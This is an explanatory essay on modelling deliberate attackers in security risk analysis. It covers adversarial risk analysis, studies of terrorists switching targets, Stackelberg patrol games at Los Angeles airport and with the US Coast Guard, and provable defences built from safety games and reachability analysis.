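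DHS also argued that the alternatives assumed that attackers knew too much. In the decision tree, a terrorist always knows which early choices will eventually kill the most people, something the US government could not always predict even after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need to use the consequences the terrorist expects, and DHS said nobody had that information. DHS also noted that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been promoting the decision tree at conferences as the best solution.

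Ezell and colleagues are right that probability theory allows a choice to be given a probability, and DHS is right that a real terrorist may pick a second-rate plan. But neither argument makes an event tree suitable for choosing between defences, because that requires a probability for each attack under each possible defence. The experts could in principle supply these, but they would have to revise their judgments about the attackers' choices for every defence under consideration.

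Brown and Cox doubt that experts can supply even one good set of probabilities. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, and conclude that expert judgments about what nations and leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. This counts against any method that relies on opinions about attackers, including the decision tree, which assumes that attackers want to do as much damage as possible.

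### Adversarial risk analysis

David Banks, a statistician on the committee, helped develop a compromise, which he set out with David Ríos Insua and Jesús Ríos in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The defender models the attacker's decision, as in game theory, but treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. The committee's report contains a similar idea, in which a computer generates many versions of a game with random payoffs and counts how often each choice is best.

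For a given defence d, the attacker is assumed to choose the attack a that makes

sum over outcomes s of P(s | d, a) × U(a, s)

as large as possible. Here P is what the attacker believes about his chances, and U is how much he values each outcome. Because the defender knows neither, the defender describes each with a probability distribution. A computer draws one possible P and U, works out that attacker's best attack, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack a comes out best is the defender's estimate of p(a | d). The defender then picks the d with the lowest expected loss.

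In the earlier example, sabotaging the plant would cost an attacker £500,000. Suppose the owner thinks the attacker could extort anything from nothing to £2 million, with all amounts equally likely. The attacker will attack if he could extort more than £500,000, so the probability of attack is 75%. If a guard raises his costs to £1.5 million, the probability falls to 25%. But suppose the attacker could extort the same amount from a neighbouring plant that costs £800,000 to sabotage. With the guard in place, he leaves the first plant alone and attacks the neighbour with a probability of 60%. The guard removes the owner's risk, but cuts the chance of an attack on either plant only from 75% to 60%.

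This answers DHS's complaint about clever terrorists, since the model uses the attacker's beliefs, even mistaken ones. It also answers the committee, because the probabilities are outputs that change with the defence. But the defender still has to judge the attacker's money, skill and motives. In Brown and Cox's example, a defender who thinks the attacker is equally likely to learn nothing or to learn about plan B should spend everything on B, for an expected loss of 120,000 lives rather than 132,000. If the chance that the attacker learns nothing is below 37.5%, the defender should split the money. Brown and Cox prefer to avoid such guesses and choose the option with the best result under the worst probabilities consistent with the facts, which here also means splitting the money.

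So far the attacker has been able to see whether there is a guard. If the owner hides this, the attacker has to estimate the chance that the owner hired one. That chance depends on what the owner expects the attacker to do, which depends on what the owner thinks the attacker believes about the owner, and so on. This infinite regress arises whenever one side must predict a choice it cannot see.

Ríos Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the analyst lacks the information to model the next one, and use a deliberately vague distribution there. If the plant has no neighbour to attack instead, the owner might assume that the attacker's estimate of the chance of a guard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The attacker's expected cost is then £1 million on average, and the probability of attack is 50%. An owner who knew more could model how the attacker arrives at his estimate,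 but would then need a vague assumption one level further up. A deeper model is not necessarily more accurate, so an analyst should check whether the recommended defence changes with the stopping point.

### Evidence that attackers switch

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the following three years. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) did an early study of what would-be hijackers did instead, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking.

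Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. A vector autoregression predicts the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of every type, so that a rise in kidnappings, for example, can follow a fall in hijackings. Intervention analysis adds a variable that marks when a policy is in force. In outline, the model is

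yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₖyₜ₋ₖ + Bzₜ + eₜ,

where yₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, zₜ marks the policies, and eₜ is whatever the model can't explain. The matrices A capture the links between types of attack, and B captures each policy's immediate effects.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations, according to the abstract of *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that other complex attacks replaced hijackings about one for one, with no change in the total number of incidents. That count treats a kidnapping and a hijacking as equal, although they may endanger very different numbers of people. The fall in attacks on diplomats shows that a defence can also reduce attacks it wasn't designed for.

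Attackers can also pursue the same people in a different place. Sandler told NSF, the US science funding agency, that fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but led to more assassinations of officials and military personnel outside them.

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which increase the resources an attack requires or reduce its chance of success, from proactive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists or destroy their resources. A metal detector is a defensive measure, so it leaves a group with people and money it can use somewhere else.

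A later study, *Testing a rational choice model*, used survival analysis to estimate how the chance of a new hijacking attempt changed over time and after each policy. Attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made arrest more certain. This supports the claim that detectors deterred hijackers, but a study of hijackings alone can't show how many turned to something else.

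The evidence on substitution is thinner than its frequent repetition suggests. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and describes displacement from hijackings to other attacks only as possible. Enders and Sandler compare periods before and after a policy, so they could credit the detectors with the effects of other changes that began at about the same time. Their work still gives a defender good reason to count attacks on neighbours as well as on the protected site.

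### What a bound of one in a million can mean

If the attack is a choice, the probability of harm under a defence d is

P(H | d) = sum over attacks a of p(a | d) × P(H | d, a),

ignoring accidents. For each attack, P(H | d, a) is a fact about machinery, and engineers can often measure it or prove a limit on it. But p(a | d) is an opinion about a person. A verifier can check that the sum is below one in a million, but it can't check the opinion.

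Suppose a company proves that its defence stops all but one in 1,000 attacks of any kind its threat model allows. Assuming at most one attempt a year, it can claim a yearly risk of harm below one in a million only if it can also claim that the yearly chance of an attempt is below one in 1,000. Even if that chance never changed, the company would need about 3,000 years without an attempt to establish this with 95% confidence. Attackers' skills and motives, and the defence itself, will have changed many times by then.

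Large populations provide usable frequencies. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* reproduces a comparison that treats a risk of one death per 100,000 people a year as bordering on unacceptable. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to increase 35-fold to reach that rate. This helps a country decide how much to worry about terrorism, but it describes attacks that took place against the defences of the time. It doesn't show what would happen if a government removed those defences, or what an attacker would do to one particular laboratory.

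The company can avoid the problem by assuming that an attack is certain and using the combined requirement from the first section. It can then claim that any attack within the threat model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm. This is 1,000 times weaker than a claim of one in a million, but it stays true even if the attacker reads the safety case. If the attacker can try repeatedly, the company also needs to limit the number of attempts.

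The company may still want to estimate the chance of an attempt, since it has to decide how much to spend. It can publish that figure separately, with the date and the names of the people whose judgment it is, and revise it whenever the defences change or attackers learn something new.

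## What does treating the attacker as a player add?

An owner who hides whether a guard is on duty has to guess what the attacker expects, the attacker has to guess what the owner expects, and so on without end. A Stackelberg game avoids this problem by assuming that the defender commits to a policy and the attacker learns it before choosing where to strike. Economists first used these games to study how rivals respond to a leading firm's decisions. The defender's policy can include random choices. If a guard spends 60% of nights at one gate and 40% at another, an attacker can learn the percentages by watching for a few months, but he can't tell where the guard will be on a given night.

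### Coverage, best reply and equilibrium

Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, set out the standard model. The defender has a list of targets and too few guards to protect them all. The coverage of a target t, written c(t), is the probability that a guard is protecting it when the attacker arrives. The attacker's expected payoff from t is

A(t) = c(t) × caught(t) + (1 − c(t)) × free(t),

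where caught(t) is what the attack is worth to him if he meets a guard and free(t) is what it is worth if he doesn't. His best reply is to attack the target with the highest A(t). The defender's expected payoff has the same form, with the defender's own values. A policy and a reply form an equilibrium if the attacker has no better reply to that policy and no other policy would leave the defender better off once the attacker had replied to it. When several targets are equally good for the attacker, researchers usually assume that he picks the one the defender minds least.

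Suppose a plant has one guard and two targets, a control room worth 10 to the defender and a fuel store worth 6. An attack fails if the guard is at the target. For now, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

An analyst who thinks the two attacks equally likely will always guard the control room, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 6, or 3. But an attacker who sees this goes to the fuel store every time, and the loss is 6. If the guard instead spends a share p of the time at the control room, an attack there costs 10(1 − p) on average and an attack on the store costs 6p. The attacker takes the larger of the two, and the larger is smallest when they are equal:

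10(1 − p) = 6p, so p = 10/16, or 62.5%.

Both attacks then cost 3.75.

| Guard's time at the control room | Average loss if he attacks the control room | Average loss if he attacks the fuel store | Loss to an attacker who knows the policy and wants the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 37.5% | 6.25 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

The analyst's figure of 3 is lower than 3.75, but the plant could achieve 3 only if the attacker kept choosing at random after seeing that the fuel store was unguarded. In the notation of the first section, the defence d is now a set of probabilities, and the plant meets the requirement L(d, b(d)) ≤ c whenever c is at least 3.75.

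### Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard

The police at Los Angeles airport have too few officers and bomb-sniffing dogs to watch every access road and all eight terminals. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), they used to run one checkpoint a day, keep it in one place all day, and rotate its location in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who recorded the locations for long enough could predict where the next checkpoint would be.

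In August 2007, Los Angeles Airport began using ARMOR, a program that solves a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker and draws each schedule at random from the solution. Computer scientist Milind Tambe, whose group at the University of Southern California built ARMOR, told Airport Technology (*Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*) that the airport worried most about a car bomb planned by people who had watched the airport for gaps. Airport safety experts supplied the payoffs. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the experts tied these to the number of lives an attack might take.

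Some of the evidence for ARMOR assumes that attackers behave as its model predicts. Under that assumption, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six dogs assigned to terminals with equal probability. Taylor and colleagues also describe laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers planned attacks in a "pirates and treasure" game. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones whether the volunteers knew everything about the defence or nothing, but terrorists may not behave as the volunteers did.

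The field evidence is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, leading to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate, but nobody knows how many weapons got past, and having a gun in a car doesn't show that the driver planned to attack the airport. Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after the police adopted ARMOR, and that the police kept using it for ten more years. But a larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would have increased seizures under almost any schedule.

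The checkpoints are mainly meant to discourage attacks, and measuring that would require counting attacks that did not happen. Switching the system off on alternate days would give a cleaner comparison, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

The US Coast Guard has released slightly better data. In April 2011 it began to schedule patrols in Boston harbour with a related program, described in *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012). Risk analysts valued each target by the economic damage and casualties an attack would cause. The program works out every route a boat can complete in the time allowed and gives each a probability. Before PROTECT, crews went out often on one day of the week and seldom on another, and on some days they visited valuable areas less than minor ones. Afterwards, no day stood out for having few patrols, and crews visited the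 valuable areas steadily.

These records show that the patrols became harder to predict. It is less clear whether the harbour became safer. A Coast Guard team of mock attackers judged that the patrols deterred them more after the change. Without extra boats, crews also reported illicit activity, which they had not documented before. But the mock attackers had also improved the guidance to crews on how to patrol, so the software doesn't account for all of the improvement. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard picked Boston partly for its "relatively simple and constrained" geography, which makes it an easier test than most ports. The Coast Guard later extended the system to New York and other ports.

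Researchers were able to run a proper experiment on a less serious problem, fare evasion on the Los Angeles metro, where offences are common and the police could share their data. The first game-based patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers off schedule. The researchers rebuilt the program to allow for such interruptions and compared it with the usual patrols over 21 days in 2013. The game-based patrols caught significantly more evaders. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes this as the largest field evaluation of security games, and describes such evaluation as a major open challenge until then. However, a rider who risks a fine is a poor stand-in for a saboteur who prepares for months, and the trial counted captures, not how many people still rode free.

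### If the attacker wants something else

So far the attacker has valued the two targets as the defender does. Suppose instead that he wants the fuel and values the store at 10 and the control room at 6, while the defender's losses stay the same. He is indifferent between them when 6(1 − p) = 10p, which gives p = 37.5%. If the guard spends a little more time than that at the control room, the attacker prefers the store, and the defender's average loss is only about 2.25.

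Knowing what the attacker wants reduces the defender's loss by 1.5. If the defender is wrong and the attacker wants to do the most damage, he attacks the control room and the loss is 6.25. Under the 62.5% policy, the loss is never more than 3.75, whatever the attacker wants, so a defender who has little intelligence about attackers should use it.

ARMOR lets the two sides' payoffs differ, partly because a terrorist might welcome the publicity even from a failed attack. Its designers tested the effect of errors in the payoffs by multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is a mild test because it doesn't change the order of the targets. Taylor and colleagues accept that an arbitrary change in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

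The estimates are even harder to make in industrial control. *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses games to choose responses to attacks on a water-treatment testbed. The researchers' earlier method required advance estimates of the value of each outcome and the chance that an attacker had taken over each component, which they concede are hard to obtain. The new version estimates both from the plant's running data. This removes some guesswork but gives the attacker a new way to distort the estimates because, as the researchers acknowledge, an intruder can feed false water levels to the controllers.

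The policy of exactly 37.5% has another weakness. It leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets, and the loss is 2.25 if he chooses the store but 6.25 if he chooses the control room. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that when the defender's payoffs are drawn at random, the best policy is, with probability one, either deterministic or unstable, meaning that the attacker has another reply, equally good for him, that hurts the defender more. Zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, are always stable. At Los Angeles airport the problem seems to have been small, since Taylor and colleagues found that three different rules for breaking ties gave the dog patrols similar results.

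The usual remedy is to move slightly past the point of indifference. If the guard spends 40% of the time at the control room, for example, the store is worth 4 to the attacker and the control room 3.6. Because the difference is only 0.4, an attacker who misjudges the best target, or settles for slightly less, can still hit the control room, at an average loss to the defender of 6. A robust policy allows for any reply whose payoff comes within a chosen margin of the best. With a margin of 1, the guard should spend about 44% of the time at the control room, and the loss is about 2.6. With a margin of 4, the guard's share of time there is again 62.5%. The margin therefore reflects how much extra loss the defender will accept to rely less on the estimate of what the attacker wants. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods of this kind but warn that they don't scale to large games.

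### If he can't see the policy, or makes mistakes

Surveillance is expensive, and an attacker may not bother with it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show that a policy chosen on the assumption that the attacker will observe it is still the defender's best choice if he does not. This holds if he strikes only one target and every team that can protect a group of targets can also protect just part of the group. The result often fails if he can strike several targets at once, as an intruder in a computer network can.

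The defender can lose less when the attacker has studied the policy. In the example where the attacker wants the fuel, the defender's loss is then about 2.25, because a small shift in the guard's hours steers the attacker to the store. If neither side sees the other's choice before choosing, the equilibrium loss is 3.75, although the guard's hours are almost the same. A defender with a good policy therefore has reason to publish it.

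An attacker may also see the policy only partly. Niu, Fu and Clark (2018), in *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks*, model a person who starts by assuming that every option is equally likely and revises this slowly. His estimate of each probability is

α × (1/n) + (1 − α) × (true probability),

where n is the number of options and α measures how strongly he clings to his first assumption. Take the original example, in which he wants to do the most damage, with α at one half. If the guard spends 74% of the time at the control room, he estimates 62% and attacks the control room, and the average loss is 2.6. A more patient observer would attack the fuel store instead, and the loss would be 4.44. A policy that exploits the attacker's ignorance works only for as long as he stays ignorant.

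Attackers make mistakes in choosing targets as well as in observing. PROTECT's designers modeled this with quantal response, in which the probability that the attacker attacks target t is proportional to e^(λA(t)). At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect rationality. Coast Guard experts advised a wide range of values for λ, and the designers chose 1.5, which gave the best average result against attackers with λ between 0.5 and 4.

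In the plant example, this model covers the range from the analyst's assumption to the game. At λ = 0, the best policy is always to guard the control room, which gives the same loss of 3 as before. At λ = 0.1, which describes a careless attacker, the guard should spend about 78% of the time there, for a loss of 3.59. That loss is only 0.16 lower than the cautious policy's, and it rises to 4.68 if the attacker is rational.

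The simulations for Boston were more favourable. When An and colleagues let coverage stray from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, the quantal-response policy beat the one designed for a perfectly rational attacker at every λ they tried. A policy designed for a rational attacker leaves several targets equally attractive to him, so he can exploit an error at any of them.

Later models also allow for attackers who learn. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which attackers' choices depend on where earlier attacks succeeded or failed. Such models need records of many attacks, which wildlife rangers have but airport police do not.

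### What a verifier has to check

A verifier can't judge a random policy by whether a single night's guarding was right or wrong. The arithmetic is the easy part. Given a list of schedules and their probabilities, the verifier checks that the guards can carry out each schedule and that the probabilities add up to 1. It then calculates the probability that each target is guarded and finds the attacker's best reply. This is quick even when the policy was very hard to find, as it can be when there are many types of attacker.

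Verifiers should check coverage figures against the schedules behind them. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two teams. One team can protect targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the other can protect 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Their assignments always overlap on one target, so together they protect only three at a time, and the best they can do for all the targets equally is 75%. Simply adding up the two targets per team would wrongly give 100%. US air marshals face this problem in practice, because each marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it began.

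The sampler, the device or program that makes the random draw, needs checking too. Suppose the plant's guard follows a cycle of eight nights, five at the control room and then three at the fuel store. The coverage is exactly 62.5%, and the verifier's arithmetic would pass it. But an attacker who knows the cycle always goes where the guard isn't, and the average loss is

0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5.

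This is twice the promised figure, and worse than the 6 that the plant would lose by leaving the fuel store open permanently. A leaked schedule has the same effect. If the attacker has a one in ten chance of seeing tonight's schedule, the expected loss rises from 3.75 to about 4.13. Taylor and colleagues' claim that knowing about ARMOR doesn't reduce its effectiveness therefore holds only when the attacker knows the probabilities but not the schedule. The defender should make each draw as late as possible and tell only those who need to know the result.

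Watching a sampler's output is a poor way to test it. Coast Guard users complained that over a 60-day trial PROTECT never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But a sampler that draws 60 starting times evenly from 24 hours will miss about two of the hours on average, so the gaps were not unusual. Observers can just as easily miss a real fault. Over 60 nights, the share that a sound sampler assigns to the control room will typically differ from 62.5% by about six percentage points, so a faulty sampler could look sound after two months. A verifier should examine the program and its source of randomness directly.

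People then have to carry out the schedule. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that officers can adjust or override ARMOR's schedule, and every override changes the coverage. If other duties take the plant's guard away 10% of the time, control room coverage falls to about 56% and the loss rises to 4.38. A guarantee therefore has to account for the hours guards actually work, as the researchers on the metro learned.

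### Average loss and catastrophe

Under the 62.5% policy, an attack on the control room succeeds more than a third of the time, and an attacker who can try five times has about a 90% chance of at least one success. The average loss of 3.75 may be a sensible measure for fare evasion, where the losses are small and the operator recovers from each, but it is a strange one for the control room of a nuclear plant. If the policies are compared by their largest possible loss instead, the fixed policy is better, because it can never lose more than 6, while the random policy can lose 10.

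Defenders of the average reply that the numbers are wrong. If losing the control room would be a catastrophe, its value should be 1,000 rather than 10. The same calculation then puts the guard there 99.4% of the time, which leaves almost no randomness. This reply is fair as long as someone can put a figure on the catastrophe, but the policy depends on that figure, and the people who choose it may disagree by a factor of 100.

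Another approach limits the chance of catastrophe separately and then minimises the average loss within that limit. In *Better Security via Randomization*, Tambe and Ordonez similarly aimed to guarantee randomness at Los Angeles airport while meeting requirements on the quality of security. If an attack on the control room may succeed at most 1% of the time, the guard must be there 99% of the time, and the average loss from an attack on the store is 5.94. The owner can then see how much the limit adds to the average loss and decide whether to pay for another guard, which would end the problem in this example. In a softer version by Niu and colleagues, each requirement has a reward, and when an attacker makes it impossible to satisfy them all, the defender satisfies those with the highest total reward. Several minor requirements can therefore outweigh a vital one unless its reward is very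 large.

The best argument for randomness is that it can deter attacks. Suppose capture is worth −8 to the attacker, staying at home is worth 0, and the guard spends 56% of the time at the control room and the rest at the fuel store. Attacking the control room is then worth 10 × 0.44 − 8 × 0.56 = −0.08 to the attacker, and attacking the store is worth 6 × 0.56 − 8 × 0.44 = −0.16. He stays at home, although the guard could have stopped only about half of his attempts. A guard who never leaves the control room can't deter him, because he can attack the store with no risk of capture. But Taylor and colleagues point out that some attackers may be determined to strike whatever the consequences. Deterrence does nothing against them, so any limit on catastrophe has to hold for an attack that has already begun.

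## How can a defence be proved against every move an attacker can make?

A random patrol limits the average loss, but some attacks still succeed. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the defender needs a plan that no sequence of attacks can defeat. Computer scientists search for such plans with safety games, two-player models in which the defender must keep the system out of forbidden states whatever the attacker does. A safety game requires a complete list of the moves each side can make, but no estimates of what the attacker wants or how likely he is to strike.

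### Working backwards from the forbidden states

A safety game is a map of all the states the system can be in, with arrows for the moves between them. Each state includes whose turn it is, and that player chooses one of the arrows leading out. The designer marks some states as forbidden, and the defender wins if the game never enters one, however long it lasts.

Suppose an attacker has to take over an office computer, then a server, then the controller that runs a plant's machinery. On each turn he can take the next machine or wait. The defender can then clean the last machine he took or leave it alone. A state is the number of machines he holds, from 0 to 3, together with whose turn it is, so there are eight states. The two in which he holds all three machines are forbidden.

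To solve the game, a computer starts a "losing set" that contains only the forbidden states, and then repeats two steps:

- It adds every state in which it is the attacker's turn and at least one of his moves leads into the set.
- It adds every state in which it is the defender's turn and all the defender's moves lead into the set.

The computer marks a position as lost for the defender if any move on the attacker's turn, or every move on the defender's turn, leads to a position already marked as lost. It repeats this until a round adds no new lost positions.

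In the example, the first round adds the state in which the attacker holds two machines and it is his turn, because he can take the controller. The state in which he holds two machines and it is the defender's turn is not added, because the defender can clean the server. The second round adds nothing. The five remaining states are the winning region, the set of states from which the defender can keep the system safe for ever. The game starts in this region, with the attacker holding no machines, so the defender can protect the plant.

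The winning region also gives the defender a plan. For each state in the region, the computer lists the defender's moves that stay inside it. This table is the action filter. Most papers call it a shield, but it is unrelated to the civilizational shield. If the attacker holds one machine, the filter lets the defender clean it or wait, but if he holds two, it permits only cleaning. An AI could run this defence and choose any permitted move, and the attacker would never get the controller, as long as the map included every move he could make.

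Now suppose the attacker can take two machines in one turn. The table compares the two calculations.

| Round | States added if he takes one machine per turn | States added if he can take two |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Holds 3, either player's turn | Holds 3, either player's turn |
| 1 | Holds 2, his turn | Holds 1 or 2, his turn |
| 2 | None | Holds 2, defender's turn |
| 3 | | Holds 0, his turn |
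| 4 | | Holds 0 or 1, defender's turn |

The faster attacker wins from every state. Reading the rounds backwards gives his plan, which is to take two machines, lose at most one to cleaning, and then take the controller.

A better defence may still exist after a red team breaks one, but no defence that uses the listed moves can work if the starting state is in the losing set. This impossibility follows from determinacy, the theorem that, from every state, exactly one player has a winning strategy. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves it for the mirror-image game in which one player tries to reach a target. From any state added to the losing set, the attacker can force the game into a state added earlier and so, step by step, into a forbidden one. The defender can keep the game out of the losing set from any state outside it.

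A verifier can check a winning region without repeating the search. It confirms that the region contains the starting state and no forbidden state, that no attacker move leads out of it, and that the defender always has a move that stays inside. The search takes time proportional to the number of moves on the map, according to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), so it is quick unless the map is huge.

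The opponent in a safety game need not be a person. Randour (2012), in *Automated synthesis of reliable and efficient systems through game theory*, designs a controller for a robot lawnmower whose opponents are the weather and a cat. The mower must never run out of battery charge or fuel, and must keep cutting the grass forever. If it mows fast, the noise may wake the cat, which attacks the mower and sends it back to its base for repairs. A worst-case proof has to assume that the cat attacks every time the mower mows fast, even if a real cat would rarely do so. Such a cat could stop the grass from ever being cut, so Randour's controller never mows fast.

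### A network of five computers

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) applied the backward computation to a small office network. It has five hosts, or computers: a gateway that faces the internet, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Six one-way links show where an intrusion can spread. One runs from the gateway to the workstation because somebody forgot to remove an old remote-access setting. The attacker starts in control of the gateway and moves first.

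Each host is in one of five conditions: clean, compromised (the attacker is inside and the defender doesn't know), detected (the defender knows), isolated by the defender, or destroyed by the attacker. On his turn, the attacker can spread from a host he holds to a linked clean host, destroy a host he holds, or do nothing. The defender can monitor a host to reveal an intruder, isolate it, restore an isolated host to a clean state, repair a destroyed one, or do nothing. No action's outcome depends on chance.

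The safety rule has two parts. The database and the backup server must never both be compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time, and at least three of the five hosts must be neither isolated nor destroyed. The second part stops the defender from protecting the data by disconnecting most of the network.

The attacker may take at most two destructive actions. The researchers add a counter to the state to track them, and delete any move that would be a third. They explain that marking a third destructive action as forbidden would fail, because the attacker could always take it and so win from every state by exceeding his limit. They also prove that deleting the attacker's moves can never shrink the defender's winning region. A designer who is unsure what the attacker can do should therefore overestimate his abilities, because a proof against a stronger attacker also covers a weaker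 one.

Five hosts, each in one of five conditions, give 3,125 combinations. Multiplying by 2 for whose turn it is, by 6 for the program's record of the safety rule and by 4 for the counter gives 150,000 states. Of these, 100,000 already break the rule. The computation adds 19,238 states to that set in the first round, 6,392 in the second, 256 in the third and 384 in the fourth, then stops. The remaining 23,730 states are the winning region, which includes the starting state. The defender can therefore keep to the rule for ever against any attacker who stays within his limit.

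Hsain and Almuhammadi give an example of play. The attacker uses the forgotten link to spread to the workstation, and the defender monitors the workstation and finds him. He spreads to the database, which the rule still allows because the backup server is clean, and the defender isolates the database. He then destroys the workstation. Three hosts are still running, including the gateway he controls. The defender now has to repair the workstation or reconnect the database, because otherwise the attacker could destroy the gateway and leave only two hosts running.

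### Five versions of the network

The researchers solved the game for this network and for four variations, and the starting state was in the winning region every time. To measure how good a position the defender could hold, they then trained two programs, one for each side, by having them play each other repeatedly. The defending program was rewarded for clean hosts and the attacking program for the opposite. The defending program could use only moves that the action filter permitted, so it never broke the safety rule.

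Each training run had 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Whenever all the hosts were clean, the attacker had a 10% chance of returning to the gateway with a fresh allowance of destructive actions. The last column of the table gives the average share of clean hosts over the final 200 episodes of ten runs.

| Version | Winning region (states) | Share of defender's actions the filter permits | Hosts kept clean |
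|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destructive actions | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must keep running | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Forgotten link removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

The winning regions of the network with 13 links and the network without the forgotten link differ by only 548 states, but the defender kept about four in five hosts clean on the network with fewer links and under one in four on the other. Extra links don't let the attacker reach any new hosts, but they give him faster and more numerous routes to the same ones. The defender can still obey the safety rule, because isolating or repairing a host doesn't depend on the links, but must do so while the attacker controls most of the network.

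The proof is sound, but it covers only what the rule requires. An owner who wants most hosts clean could add that to the rule. The computer would then either find a filter that keeps, say, three hosts clean at all times or prove that none exists. The verdict under the original rule doesn't help an owner choose between designs, since the researchers also found that all 90 randomly generated networks they tested were defensible. A larger winning region isn't always a better sign either. The version in the fourth row has the largest one because its rule is less strict.

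The percentages in the last column aren't guarantees, because a cleverer attacker might do better than the one the program learned to play. In the third version, for more than half of the training, the attacker with no limit on destructive actions did less damage than the one limited to two. It wasted many of its trial moves destroying hosts it already held, which doesn't reduce the number of clean ones. Stopping the test early would have made the more capable attacker look less dangerous.

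The model is much simpler than a real network. It has five hosts, and each extra host would multiply the number of states by at least five. The players also take turns, whereas a real attacker with automated tools may make several moves before the defender responds, and the example of the three machines shows how much a second move can matter.

The most serious simplification is that both players see the complete state. In the model, a compromised host is one whose compromise the defender doesn't know about, yet the filter permits actions as if the defender did know. A defence that passes this test may therefore depend on isolating a host because of an intrusion the defender hasn't detected. Hsain and Almuhammadi acknowledge that hidden information, simultaneous moves and chance would each need a different solver.

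### Levels, speeds and other continuous quantities

A computer can't list every state of a water tank, because the level can take any value, but it can still calculate the boundary of the winning region.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the pump that fills a tank and can raise the level by up to 3 cm a minute. The defender controls a drain that can lower the level by up to 4 cm a minute, but its rate can increase by only 1 cm a minute each minute. If the drain is closed when the attacker turns the pump to full, the level rises for three minutes even if the defender starts opening the drain at once, by 3 × 3 − 3²/2 = 4.5 cm. The defender must therefore start to open the drain before the level comes within 4.5 cm of the brim. If the drain is already lowering the level at q cm a minute, the margin needed is (3 − q)²/2 cm, or 2 cm when q is 1.

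Engineers calculate such boundaries for more complicated systems with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain as a game between two players. Write x for the state, a for the defender's control and b for the attacker's. The state changes at the rate f(x, a, b). Let g(x) be the distance from x to the forbidden region, counted as negative inside it, and let G(x, t) be the distance at the end of the period if both sides play as well as they can from state x at time t. Then

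∂G/∂t + max over a, min over b, of ∇G · f(x, a, b) = 0, with G = g at the end.

The term ∇G · f is the rate at which a pair of choices changes the distance. The defender picks a to make this rate as large as possible, and the attacker then picks b to make it as small as possible. The solver works backwards from the end of the period, as in a safety game. States where G is at or below zero are lost. A slightly different equation covers an attacker who enters the forbidden region at any time during the period, not just at the end.

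One example is two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The losing region contains every combination of positions from which the second aircraft could come within five miles of the first, however well the first one flew. An autopilot that keeps the first aircraft out of that region will keep the two at least five miles apart whatever the other pilot does, whether deliberately or by mistake.

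The order of "max" and "min" gives the attacker an advantage. He sees what the defender is doing at each instant and can respond at once, but, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, he can't anticipate what the defender will do later. The calculation therefore errs on the side of caution. This need not restrict normal operation much if the filter intervenes only near the boundary, like those in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026). With such a filter, the tank's operators could set the drain as they liked until the level approached the margin.

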